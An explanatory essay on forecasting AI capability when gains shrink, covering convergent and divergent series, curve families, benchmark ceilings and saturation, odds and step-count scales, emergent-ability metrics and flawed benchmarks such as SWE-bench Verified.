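# Extrapolating AI capability when gains shrink: limits, unbounded growth and the choice of scale

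## What does it mean for AI capability gains to shrink?

Extrapolating AI capability means predicting how capable future AI systems will be from measurements of past ones. A forecaster chooses a capability measure (a rule that assigns a number to a system's ability), plots the numbers for successive models, fits a curve and extends it. The result is hardest to interpret when gains shrink, meaning that the difference between one value and the next is smaller each time.

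Suppose three successive models score 100, 120 and 130 on a scale with no maximum. One forecaster expects the gain to keep halving, so that later models add 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 points, and none reaches 140. Another expects the gains to follow the sequence 20/1, 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 and so on. Under that rule, the fifth model passes 140 and scores eventually grow past any limit. Both rules fit the three scores exactly, and their predictions for the next model differ by less than two points.

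Real disputes have taken this form for several years. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the mostly modest improvements in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 Turbo as a sign that progress was slowing. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous OpenAI staff later told reporters that a model known as Orion had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The dispute was still unsettled in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described a Stanford study's claim that scaling, the strategy of building ever larger models, is hitting limits. Ten days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new evaluations from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated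 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the finding as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, with weaker results on tasks that require judgment.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "diminishing returns", which people use for a fall in absolute gains, in percentage gains, or in the gain per unit of input. These claims have different implications for a forecast.

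Absolute gains shrink when each step adds fewer points than the last. For example, scores that rise from 60 to 75, then 83, then 87 have gains of 15, 8 and 4 points.

Percentage gains shrink when each step adds a smaller share of the level already reached. If a series of positive scores rises by shrinking absolute amounts, its percentage gains shrink too, because each increase is smaller and the base is larger. But percentage gains can also shrink while absolute gains grow. A series that runs 100, 120, 142, 166 rises by 20, 22 and 24 points, while its percentage gains fall from 20% to about 18% and then 17%. The square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on) also rise by more each time, and they grow without limit even though their percentage growth falls towards zero. A falling growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

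Returns to input shrink when each extra dollar or unit of computing power improves a model less than the one before. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its developer multiplies computing power by ten. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 extra units, going from 10 to 100 takes 90, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900, so the points gained per extra unit fall by a factor of ten at each step. But a developer who multiplies computing power by ten every year still gains 10 points every year.

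In an older set of projections from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. The first ten points thus cost about $9 million each, the next five about $180 million each, and the last ten about $100 billion each. The gain per tenfold increase in budget also fell, from 10 points to 5 and then to an average of 3.3. Record pass rates had already overtaken these figures when CSET published them, because users had found more inventive ways to apply the models, so budget was only one of the inputs.

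The economist Scott Sumner illustrated diminishing returns with the example of reading textbooks in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. Someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and probably not twice as much. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that this should not have surprised anyone in the field. Returns to data "have always diminished, right from the start", and developers had measured how fast and planned their models accordingly. Gwern thought the open questions were how fast returns diminish, why, and whether something had recently gone wrong beyond the expected decline.

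How much a decline matters depends on how fast the input grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product of these factors is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. Each factor is considerably uncertain.

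Two simple assumptions then lead to very different forecasts. If capability rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, it grows linearly over time. If each tenfold increase instead multiplies capability by 1.26, capability doubles roughly every three years, as long as effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. Returns still diminish severely in the second case, since each doubling of capability takes about a thousand times as much effective compute. Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, "or anything in-between".

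The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that improving AI meets diminishing returns "at every step". Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that the underlying models are still improving at a steady and impressive rate. Both claims can be true because Naam is talking about output per unit of effort and Smith about output per year. They would conflict only if effort stopped growing fast enough to offset the diminishing returns. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes a related effect among competitors, in which the lead of the best-funded developers eventually narrows even while their budgets keep rising, because each extra dollar buys a smaller improvement.

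### The candidate curves

Forecasters mostly choose among six curves. In the formulas below, y is the capability measure and x is the variable on the horizontal axis. The constants a, b and k are positive, L is a ceiling that the curve approaches but never passes, and m is a midpoint.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bx | Adds the same amount at every step | None |
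| Logarithmic | y = a + b ln x | Adds the same amount each time x doubles | None |
| Power law | y = ax^k | Multiplies y by the same factor each time x doubles | None |
| Exponential | y = ae^(bx) | Multiplies y by the same factor at every step | None |
| Exponential approach to a ceiling | y = L − ae^(−bx) | Closes the same fraction of the remaining gap at every step | L |
| Logistic sigmoid | y = L / (1 + e^(−b(x − m))) | Rises slowly, then fast, then levels off | L |

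Absolute gains shrink from the start on the logarithmic curve, the exponential approach, and a power law whose exponent k is below 1. On the logistic curve, they shrink once x passes the midpoint m. A forecaster who knows only that gains are shrinking therefore can't rule out any of these four curves. Only the exponential approach and the logistic curve have a ceiling.

Far from its midpoint m, the logistic curve resembles two of the other curves. Far to the left of m, the term e^(−b(x − m)) is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the formula reduces to y ≈ Le^(b(x − m)), an ordinary exponential. At m, the curve reaches half its ceiling and is steepest. This is the inflection point, where gains stop growing and begin to shrink. Far to the right, the remaining gap to the ceiling closes by a nearly constant fraction at each step, as on the exponential approach.

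Unbounded growth can also mean very little in practice. The square root and the natural logarithm of x both grow without bound. The square root, a power law with an exponent of one half, reaches 100 when x is 10,000, but the logarithm reaches 100 only when x is about 27 followed by 42 zeros, which is beyond any conceivable budget.

A power law with a negative exponent falls instead of rising. Researchers use this kind to describe how prediction error drops as models grow, and they often add a constant for the error that no amount of computing power removes. Error then cannot fall below that constant, and a capability measure defined as the reduction in error would have an upper limit even though the underlying law is a power law.

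### What forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right, so the score cannot exceed 100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where models of quite different ability all score close to zero.

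An index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI infers how hard each one is by comparing models tested on several of them. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set its numbers by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage gains on such a scale are meaningless. The step from 130 to 150 is a rise of 15%, but subtracting 100 from every score would make it a rise of 67% without changing the differences between models. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has climbed in a straight line since September 2024, and percentage gains along a rising straight line always shrink, even though the gain in points per year stays the same.

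A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted this formula to each model's successes and failures:

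p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not, as the name might suggest, how long an AI can work unattended. The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours.

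### What to fix before extrapolating

A forecaster has to settle the scale, the horizontal axis and the family of curves before a trend line means anything.

Whether gains grow, hold steady or shrink can depend on the scale alone. If five imaginary models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, their gains in hours double each time. When the ECI was launched, 5 points on it corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so the same models would gain about 5 points each time on that index. On a benchmark made up entirely of one-hour tasks, the formula of Kwa and colleagues, with β set to 1 and natural logarithms, predicts scores of 50, 67, 80, 89 and 94%, so the gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 13, 9 and 5.

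Even on a logarithmic scale, equal gains in time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice.

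Whether gains appear to shrink can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows calendar time, model generations or computing power. If a developer moves from yearly releases worth 10 points each to half-yearly releases worth 6, gains shrink per generation but grow per year. Generations also differ in size. In the Econlib discussion, gwern pointed out that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took around a hundred times more computing power, so a successor trained with only ten times more should look like a smaller advance. Changing the axis can also reveal an acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark index for Anthropic's models has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, which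 implies that each multiple of training compute came with a larger gain than it used to.

The remaining choice is the family of curves, and two papers from February 2026 chose differently. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted an exponential with a doubling time of about seven months and extended it through some twelve doublings, to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", though it left open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. They did not offer this as a forecast, and they accept that data alone cannot rule out either shape. They argue that growth will plateau because much of the recent improvement came from training models to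 reason step by step, and they expect gains from that source to level off unless a new breakthrough replaces it.

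## When do shrinking gains add up to a limit?

How fast the gains shrink decides whether a rising score approaches a limit or eventually passes every level anyone could name.

A score has a limit only if its gains shrink all the way towards zero. Suppose the gains are 50, 30, 20, 15, 12.5 and so on, each halfway between the previous gain and 10. They shrink forever, but every gain is larger than 10, so a hundred gains add more than 1,000 points, a thousand add more than 10,000, and the score has no limit.

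Shrinking to zero is still not enough. Some gains dwindle to almost nothing and add up to an infinite total all the same.

### Two rules that agree on three scores

In this example, a score starts at 100 and first rises by 50 points. The scores are plain numbers, and whether such numbers could be meaningful as IQs is a separate question.

Under a halving rule, each gain is half the one before: 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. Under a harmonic rule, the nth gain is 50/n: 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on. From a starting score of 100, both rules give 150 and then 175. The next score is 187.5 under the halving rule and 191.7 under the harmonic rule, a difference of about four points. One gain later, the harmonic score reaches 204, which is above the halving score's limit of 200.

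The score approaches a limit of 200 because each gain closes half of the remaining gap. It starts 100 points short, so the first gain leaves a gap of 50, the second leaves 25, and after n gains the gap is 100/2^n. The gap never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below any positive amount.

The same reasoning works for any constant ratio r between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call the result a geometric series. If the first gain is a, the total after n gains is

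S = a + ar + ar² + … + ar^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by r shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the new equation from the original cancels every term except the first and the last, leaving S(1 − r) = a(1 − r^n). As n grows, r^n shrinks to zero, so the total approaches a/(1 − r). With a = 50 and r = 0.5, the total approaches 100, which puts the limit at 200.

The limit is very sensitive to the ratio r when r is close to 1. With the same start and the same first gain, a ratio of 0.9 gives a limit of 600, 0.95 gives 1,100, and 0.99 gives 5,100. The early scores differ much less. After three gains, the score is 235.5 with a ratio of 0.9 and 248.5 with 0.99. A forecaster who is sure that a ceiling exists may therefore have little idea where it is.

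### Why the harmonic total has no limit

The harmonic rule is named after the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, credits the first proof that this sum has no limit to the fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme. His proof was then lost for several centuries. Pietro Mengoli proved the result again in 1647, and Johann Bernoulli did so in 1687.

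Oresme set aside the first two terms and grouped the rest into blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first block, 1/3 + 1/4, is larger than 1/4 + 1/4, which is one half. The next block, from 1/5 to 1/8, has four terms, none smaller than 1/8, so it also exceeds one half. Every later block does too, because each has twice as many terms as the one before and its smallest term is half as large. The sum contains infinitely many of these blocks, so it passes every finite number.

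In the worked example, each block adds more than 25 points to the score, but the blocks get longer very quickly, so the score grows slowly. Each time the total number of gains doubles, the score rises by roughly 35 points (50 times the natural logarithm of 2). A score that follows the harmonic rule closely follows a logarithmic curve when plotted against the number of gains.

### The threshold

The two rules belong to different families, so comparing them does not show where the boundary between limited and unlimited growth lies. Gains of the form 50/n^p can produce either outcome, depending on the exponent p, which sets how fast the gains shrink. The harmonic rule is the case p = 1. The total has a limit only if p is greater than 1.

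Grouping the terms 1/n^p into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on also proves this. When p is 2, the first three blocks are 1, then 1/4 + 1/9, then 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36 + 1/49. No term in a block is larger than the block's first term, so the blocks come to at most 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. These upper bounds form a geometric series that totals 2, so the gains total at most 2. For other values of p, the ratio between successive bounds is 1/2^(p−1), which is below 1 whenever p is greater than 1, so the total again has a limit. If p is 1 or less, every gain is at least as large as the corresponding harmonic gain, so the total has no limit.

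The table shows what this means for a score that starts at 100 and first gains 50.

| Exponent p | Score after 100 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,029 | None |
| 1 | 359 | None |
| 1.01 | 354 | 5,129 |
| 1.5 | 220.6 | 230.6 |
| 2 | 181.7 | 182.2 |

Exponents of 1 and 1.01 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but after a hundred gains the two scores are only about five points apart. No capability measure has a hundred successive gains known that precisely.

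In the row for 1.5, the score approaches its ceiling much more slowly than under the halving rule, where each gain closes half the remaining gap. After 100 gains the score is still 10 points short, and closing half of that gap takes about 300 more gains.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, Ord (2026) points out that a quantity still grows without bound if its nth increase is 1/(n log n), which shrinks faster than 1/n. If the nth increase is 1/(n (log n)²) instead, the quantity approaches a limit. Unbounded growth this close to the threshold is very slow. If the gains are 50/(n ln n), starting at n = 2, the number of gains needed to add 500 points has more than 4,000 digits. For any rule that has no limit, mathematicians can construct another that also has no limit but grows more slowly.

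### What a run of gains can establish

A forecaster might try to detect a limit by dividing each gain by the one before it. Under the halving rule, this ratio is always 1/2. Under the harmonic rule, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. If the ratios stay at or below some fixed number smaller than 1 forever, there is a limit, because the total can't exceed that of a geometric series with that ratio and the same first gain. In the worked example, if the ratios never rise above 0.9, the limit is at most 600.

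If the ratio of each gain to the one before climbs towards 1, the total may or may not have a limit. For example, the ratios for gains of 50/n² climb towards 1 (1/4, 4/9, 9/16, 16/25 and so on), but the total approaches a limit of about 82 points.

Whether a score has a limit depends on gains that have not happened yet. After any finite record of gains, however long and precise, the score has a limit if each later gain is half the one before, and none if later gains follow the harmonic rule. The past gains affect only how high the limit is. This is also true when past gains have been growing, so a long record of acceleration doesn't prove that a score will rise without limit.

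Ord similarly concludes that measuring feedback loops in AI research over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the shape of the underlying relationship. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence, which seems right for gains as well. After ten gains, each half the size of the one before, the halving rule is a much better guess for the eleventh than the harmonic rule. But the pattern supports a claim about the distant future only if whatever produced it continues.

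### Having a limit and passing a level

Even if AI capability had no limit, a given level could still be out of reach in practice. The harmonic sum first exceeds 6 at its 227th term, according to *A002387* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), so the harmonic score passes 400 only at the 227th gain. Each further 50 points multiplies the total number of gains needed by about 2.7, so the score passes 450 at the 616th gain and 500 at the 1,674th.

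By contrast, a score whose gains shrink by only 1% each time (50, 49.5, 49.0 and so on) has a limit of 5,100, because its gains form a geometric series with a ratio of 0.99. It passes 400 at the seventh gain. When the harmonic score reaches 400, this one is at about 4,590.

The harmonic score grows without limit, so it must eventually overtake the other score, which has a ceiling. To reach 5,100, it needs a harmonic sum of 100, which takes about 1.5 × 10^43 gains by the approximation in the OEIS entry. A developer who had achieved one gain every second since the Big Bang would now score about 2,160.

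| Level to pass | Each gain half the last | nth gain is 50/n | Each gain 1% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 4 gains | 3 gains | 2 gains |
| 250 | Never | 11 gains | 4 gains |
| 400 | Never | 227 gains | 7 gains |
| 1,000 | Never | About 37 million gains | 20 gains |
| 5,000 | Never | About 2 × 10^42 gains | 390 gains |
| 5,100 | Never | About 1.5 × 10^43 gains | Never |

For most levels in the table, the harmonic rule's forecast is closer to that of one of the two rules with a limit than those two forecasts are to each other. At 190, all three rules give nearly the same answer. Under the halving rule the score never reaches 1,000, and under the harmonic rule it takes 37 million gains, which for any practical purpose is the same forecast. Only the score whose gains shrink by 1% each time reaches 1,000 soon.

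A useful forecast therefore estimates when the score will pass a specific level. A limit matters a great deal if it lies below that level, as it does for the halving rule and a level of 250, but it has little effect on the forecast if it lies far above. If we know roughly what score a job requires, we can often estimate when AI systems will be able to do it without settling whether the score has a limit.

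Ord takes a similar view of models in which a quantity becomes infinite at a fixed date. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. But if capability levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a curve with no ceiling may still describe a very large range of capabilities before it fails. He also distinguishes limits on intelligence itself from limits on a particular kind of hardware or algorithm, since the best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best system that could run on the same computing power. A limit calculated from a series of shrinking gains could be of the second kind. If the halving rule describes the gains from one method, its ceiling of 200 applies to that method, and a better method would start a new series of gains.

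### From steps to years

So far the horizontal axis has counted gains. To predict when a score will reach a given level, a forecaster also needs to know how long each gain takes. If developers achieve two gains a year, the harmonic score takes more than 113 years to pass 400, while the score whose gains shrink by 1% each time takes three and a half years.

Steps can take different amounts of time. Suppose the nth gain under the harmonic rule takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months. Each step adds 50/n points in 1/n years, which is a constant rate of 50 points a year. Plotted by date, the score rises in a straight line and passes 400 after six years.

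A score plotted by date can also rise in a straight line right up to a limit. If each gain is half the previous one and each step takes half as long as the one before, starting from one year, the score again rises at a steady 50 points a year until it reaches its limit of 200 after two years.

That example requires infinitely many steps in two years. Ord describes an older model with the same feature, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In that model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord proves that a quantity built up in steps passes every level by a finite date only if the step times add up to a finite total and the gains do not. This result bears mainly on AI systems that build their own successors.

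He thinks it highly unlikely that step times can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and a minimum step time changes the forecast considerably. If no step in the straight-line example can take less than a month, the line holds for only the first twelve gains, which take about three years and bring the score to 255. After that, every gain takes a month and is smaller than the last, so the score rises more slowly over time as well as from one generation to the next. It passes 400 after about 21 years instead of six.

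## How do benchmark ceilings affect the shape of a trend?

On a benchmark scored as a percentage, models that keep improving must eventually gain fewer points each time, because fewer points are left below 100. Gains near the top can therefore shrink whether AI progress is slowing, steady or speeding up.

### Four models on three scales

Suppose four successive models answer 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% of a benchmark's questions correctly. The gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points. Each gain is half the previous one, so the scores approach a limit of 100% if the pattern continues.

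The same results look different as odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The first model gets nine questions right for every one it gets wrong, so its odds are 9. The later models have odds of 19, 39 and 79. The odds roughly double each time because each model makes half as many errors as the one before.

A third scale counts how many steps in a row a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. If the model completes each step with probability p, its chance of completing two steps is p × p, and its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives

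p^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p

With p = 0.9, n is about 6.6, so six steps is the most the model has a better than even chance of completing.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success | Steps in a row at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | – | 9 | 6.6 |
| Second | 95% | 5 | 19 | 13.5 |
| Third | 97.5% | 2.5 | 39 | 27 |
| Fourth | 98.75% | 1.25 | 79 | 55 |

The last column doubles for the same reason the odds do. When p is close to 1, ln p is about −(1 − p), so n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles n.

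The step count n depends on three strong assumptions: every step is equally hard, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from a mistake. If a model with 90% step accuracy could notice and repair half of its errors, it would perform like a model with 95%, and n would rise from 6.6 to 13.5. If errors came in clusters, a model with the same average accuracy would have longer runs without a mistake, and the formula would underestimate n. The calculation also treats benchmark questions as steps in a longer task, which is more natural for arithmetic than for chemistry exam questions.

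*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, examines four graphs that the management professor Ethan Mollick offered as evidence of exponential progress. All four show percentages, and the essay correctly rejects Mollick's exponential curves because they must eventually pass 100%. It then argues that the scores, taken at face value, are evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". But percentage scores would level off even if the models' error rate kept halving at regular intervals.

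One of the graphs shows GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human experts. The essay treats the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 as a sign of slowing progress because it added only 12 points, less than any earlier step. But that step took the score from 71% to 83%, which doubled the odds from about 2.4 to 4.9 in roughly three months. Earlier steps may have multiplied the odds by even more, in which case progress slowed on both scales, but the number of points gained isn't enough to determine this.

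### When two scales agree about a limit

If the error rate in the example keeps halving, the percentage approaches 100 while the odds and the step count grow without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth in either one implies unbounded growth in the other, so this kind of difference can arise only between measures that are not similar. The odds and the step count are similar because each goes to infinity exactly when the error rate goes to zero, but the percentage is not similar to either.

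Two similar measures can produce curves of different shapes even when neither has a ceiling. Ord gives the example of chess. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

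An unbounded scale can also make a modest achievement look dramatic. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If this average went to infinity on a particular date, the system would reach 100% reliability on that date. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. In the example of the four models, an infinite step count would mean that a model never makes mistakes on steps of this difficulty, though it could still fail at harder ones.

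An unbounded scale does not remove a real limit. Suppose that something in the models' training keeps the error rate from ever falling below 1%. The percentage correct then cannot exceed 99, the odds of success cannot exceed 99 to 1, and the step count cannot exceed about 69. The fourth model has reached 55 steps, so the fifth could not double that to 110. A forecaster who extends the doubling trend assumes that no such floor exists.

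### Do small gains in accuracy matter over long tasks?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can hide progress on long ones. If the longest task a model can complete half the time starts at one step and doubles in length every year, the accuracy it needs on each step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. On a benchmark of single steps, this steady exponential growth in task length would look like a slowdown.

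They then tested how far real models could get on a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Five of the seven models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn more than half the time. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first step was nearly identical. A benchmark that tested only the first step would have shown little of this difference.

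The experiment also showed that errors were not independent. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the conversation was the only cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models showed this effect too, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Length also mattered. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their first-step accuracy overstates how long a run they can complete without a mistake.

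A second test measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, with 0.8 in place of 0.5, these results correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A benchmark of single steps would have placed the three models within 0.2 percentage points of one another, although GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

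These were the leading models of 2025, and the task was artificial. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real tasks, a model can choose among many actions at each point and can sometimes undo a mistake. The results show that a tiny gain in percentage points can matter a great deal when a task has many steps, but how many valuable tasks have that structure is a separate question. It also affects "half-life" models of AI agents, which use the same formula but count minutes of work instead of steps.

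### Metrics that produce sudden jumps

The scoring formula can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a benchmark gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are correct. The scores are then about 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Equal gains of ten points per digit produce gains of roughly 5, 9, 16 and 26 points in the score.

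In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that the way performance was measured could explain "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. They gave arithmetic problems to models in the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers in two ways. When an answer had to match exactly, performance on longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they counted the wrong tokens (the units of text that a model produces), performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the task at all, scored above chance.

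They then examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give an answer full credit or none.

Critics replied that smooth metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, one of the smooth metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75, half the first model's score, even though both models ignore the question.

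*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some apparent jumps but not all. Researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations within single training runs. A sudden rise on an all-or-nothing benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in ability unless a second metric shows it too.

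### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark allows. They call it stagnant when the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level.

To measure this, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divided it by the statistical noise expected from a test of that size. Their index is

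S = exp(−(gap / noise)²)

A value near 1 means the benchmark no longer separates the top five models. For example, if the best model on a 400-question benchmark scores 98.75% and the fifth-best scores 97.5%, the index is 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Of those 29, 14 had an index of at least 0.9. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

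The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats noise. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, so a 400-question test counts as if it had 20. With all 400 questions, the index in the example falls from 0.92 to 0.18. When they used full question counts across their data, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only about 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category.

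The index alone also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models that all score around 40% would have a high index, but they might share a weakness that the next training method removes. A cluster of similar scores far below 100% is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit.

Individual benchmarks have quickly gone from very low scores to saturation. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Scores on GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks in Mollick's graphs, had climbed from about 12% to about 94% by March 2026. His graph for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, showed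 no model above 40% at that time.

### False ceilings

Scores can level off below 100% because some questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check solutions to 500 programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all of those tests would score about 84%.

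A false ceiling also distorts the trend when percentages are converted to odds. Suppose the four models from the first example have true success rates of 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, but every answer to 16.4% of the questions is marked wrong. Their measured scores are about 75%, 79%, 82% and 83%. The true odds roughly double each time, while the measured odds rise only from 3.0 to 3.9, 4.4 and 4.7. A forecaster who switched to odds to avoid the ceiling at 100% would still wrongly conclude that progress was slowing.

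A model can pass a faulty test if it saw the problem and its official solution during training, because it may reproduce the exact code the test accepts. OpenAI found in its audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and Akhtar and colleagues note that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect such exposure. The benchmark can therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

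FrontierMath also needed corrections, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The score of about 5% at launch and GPT-6 Astra's 98% therefore come from different sets of problems. The corrections alone can't explain an improvement that large, but they make it harder to reconstruct the shape of the curve between the two scores.

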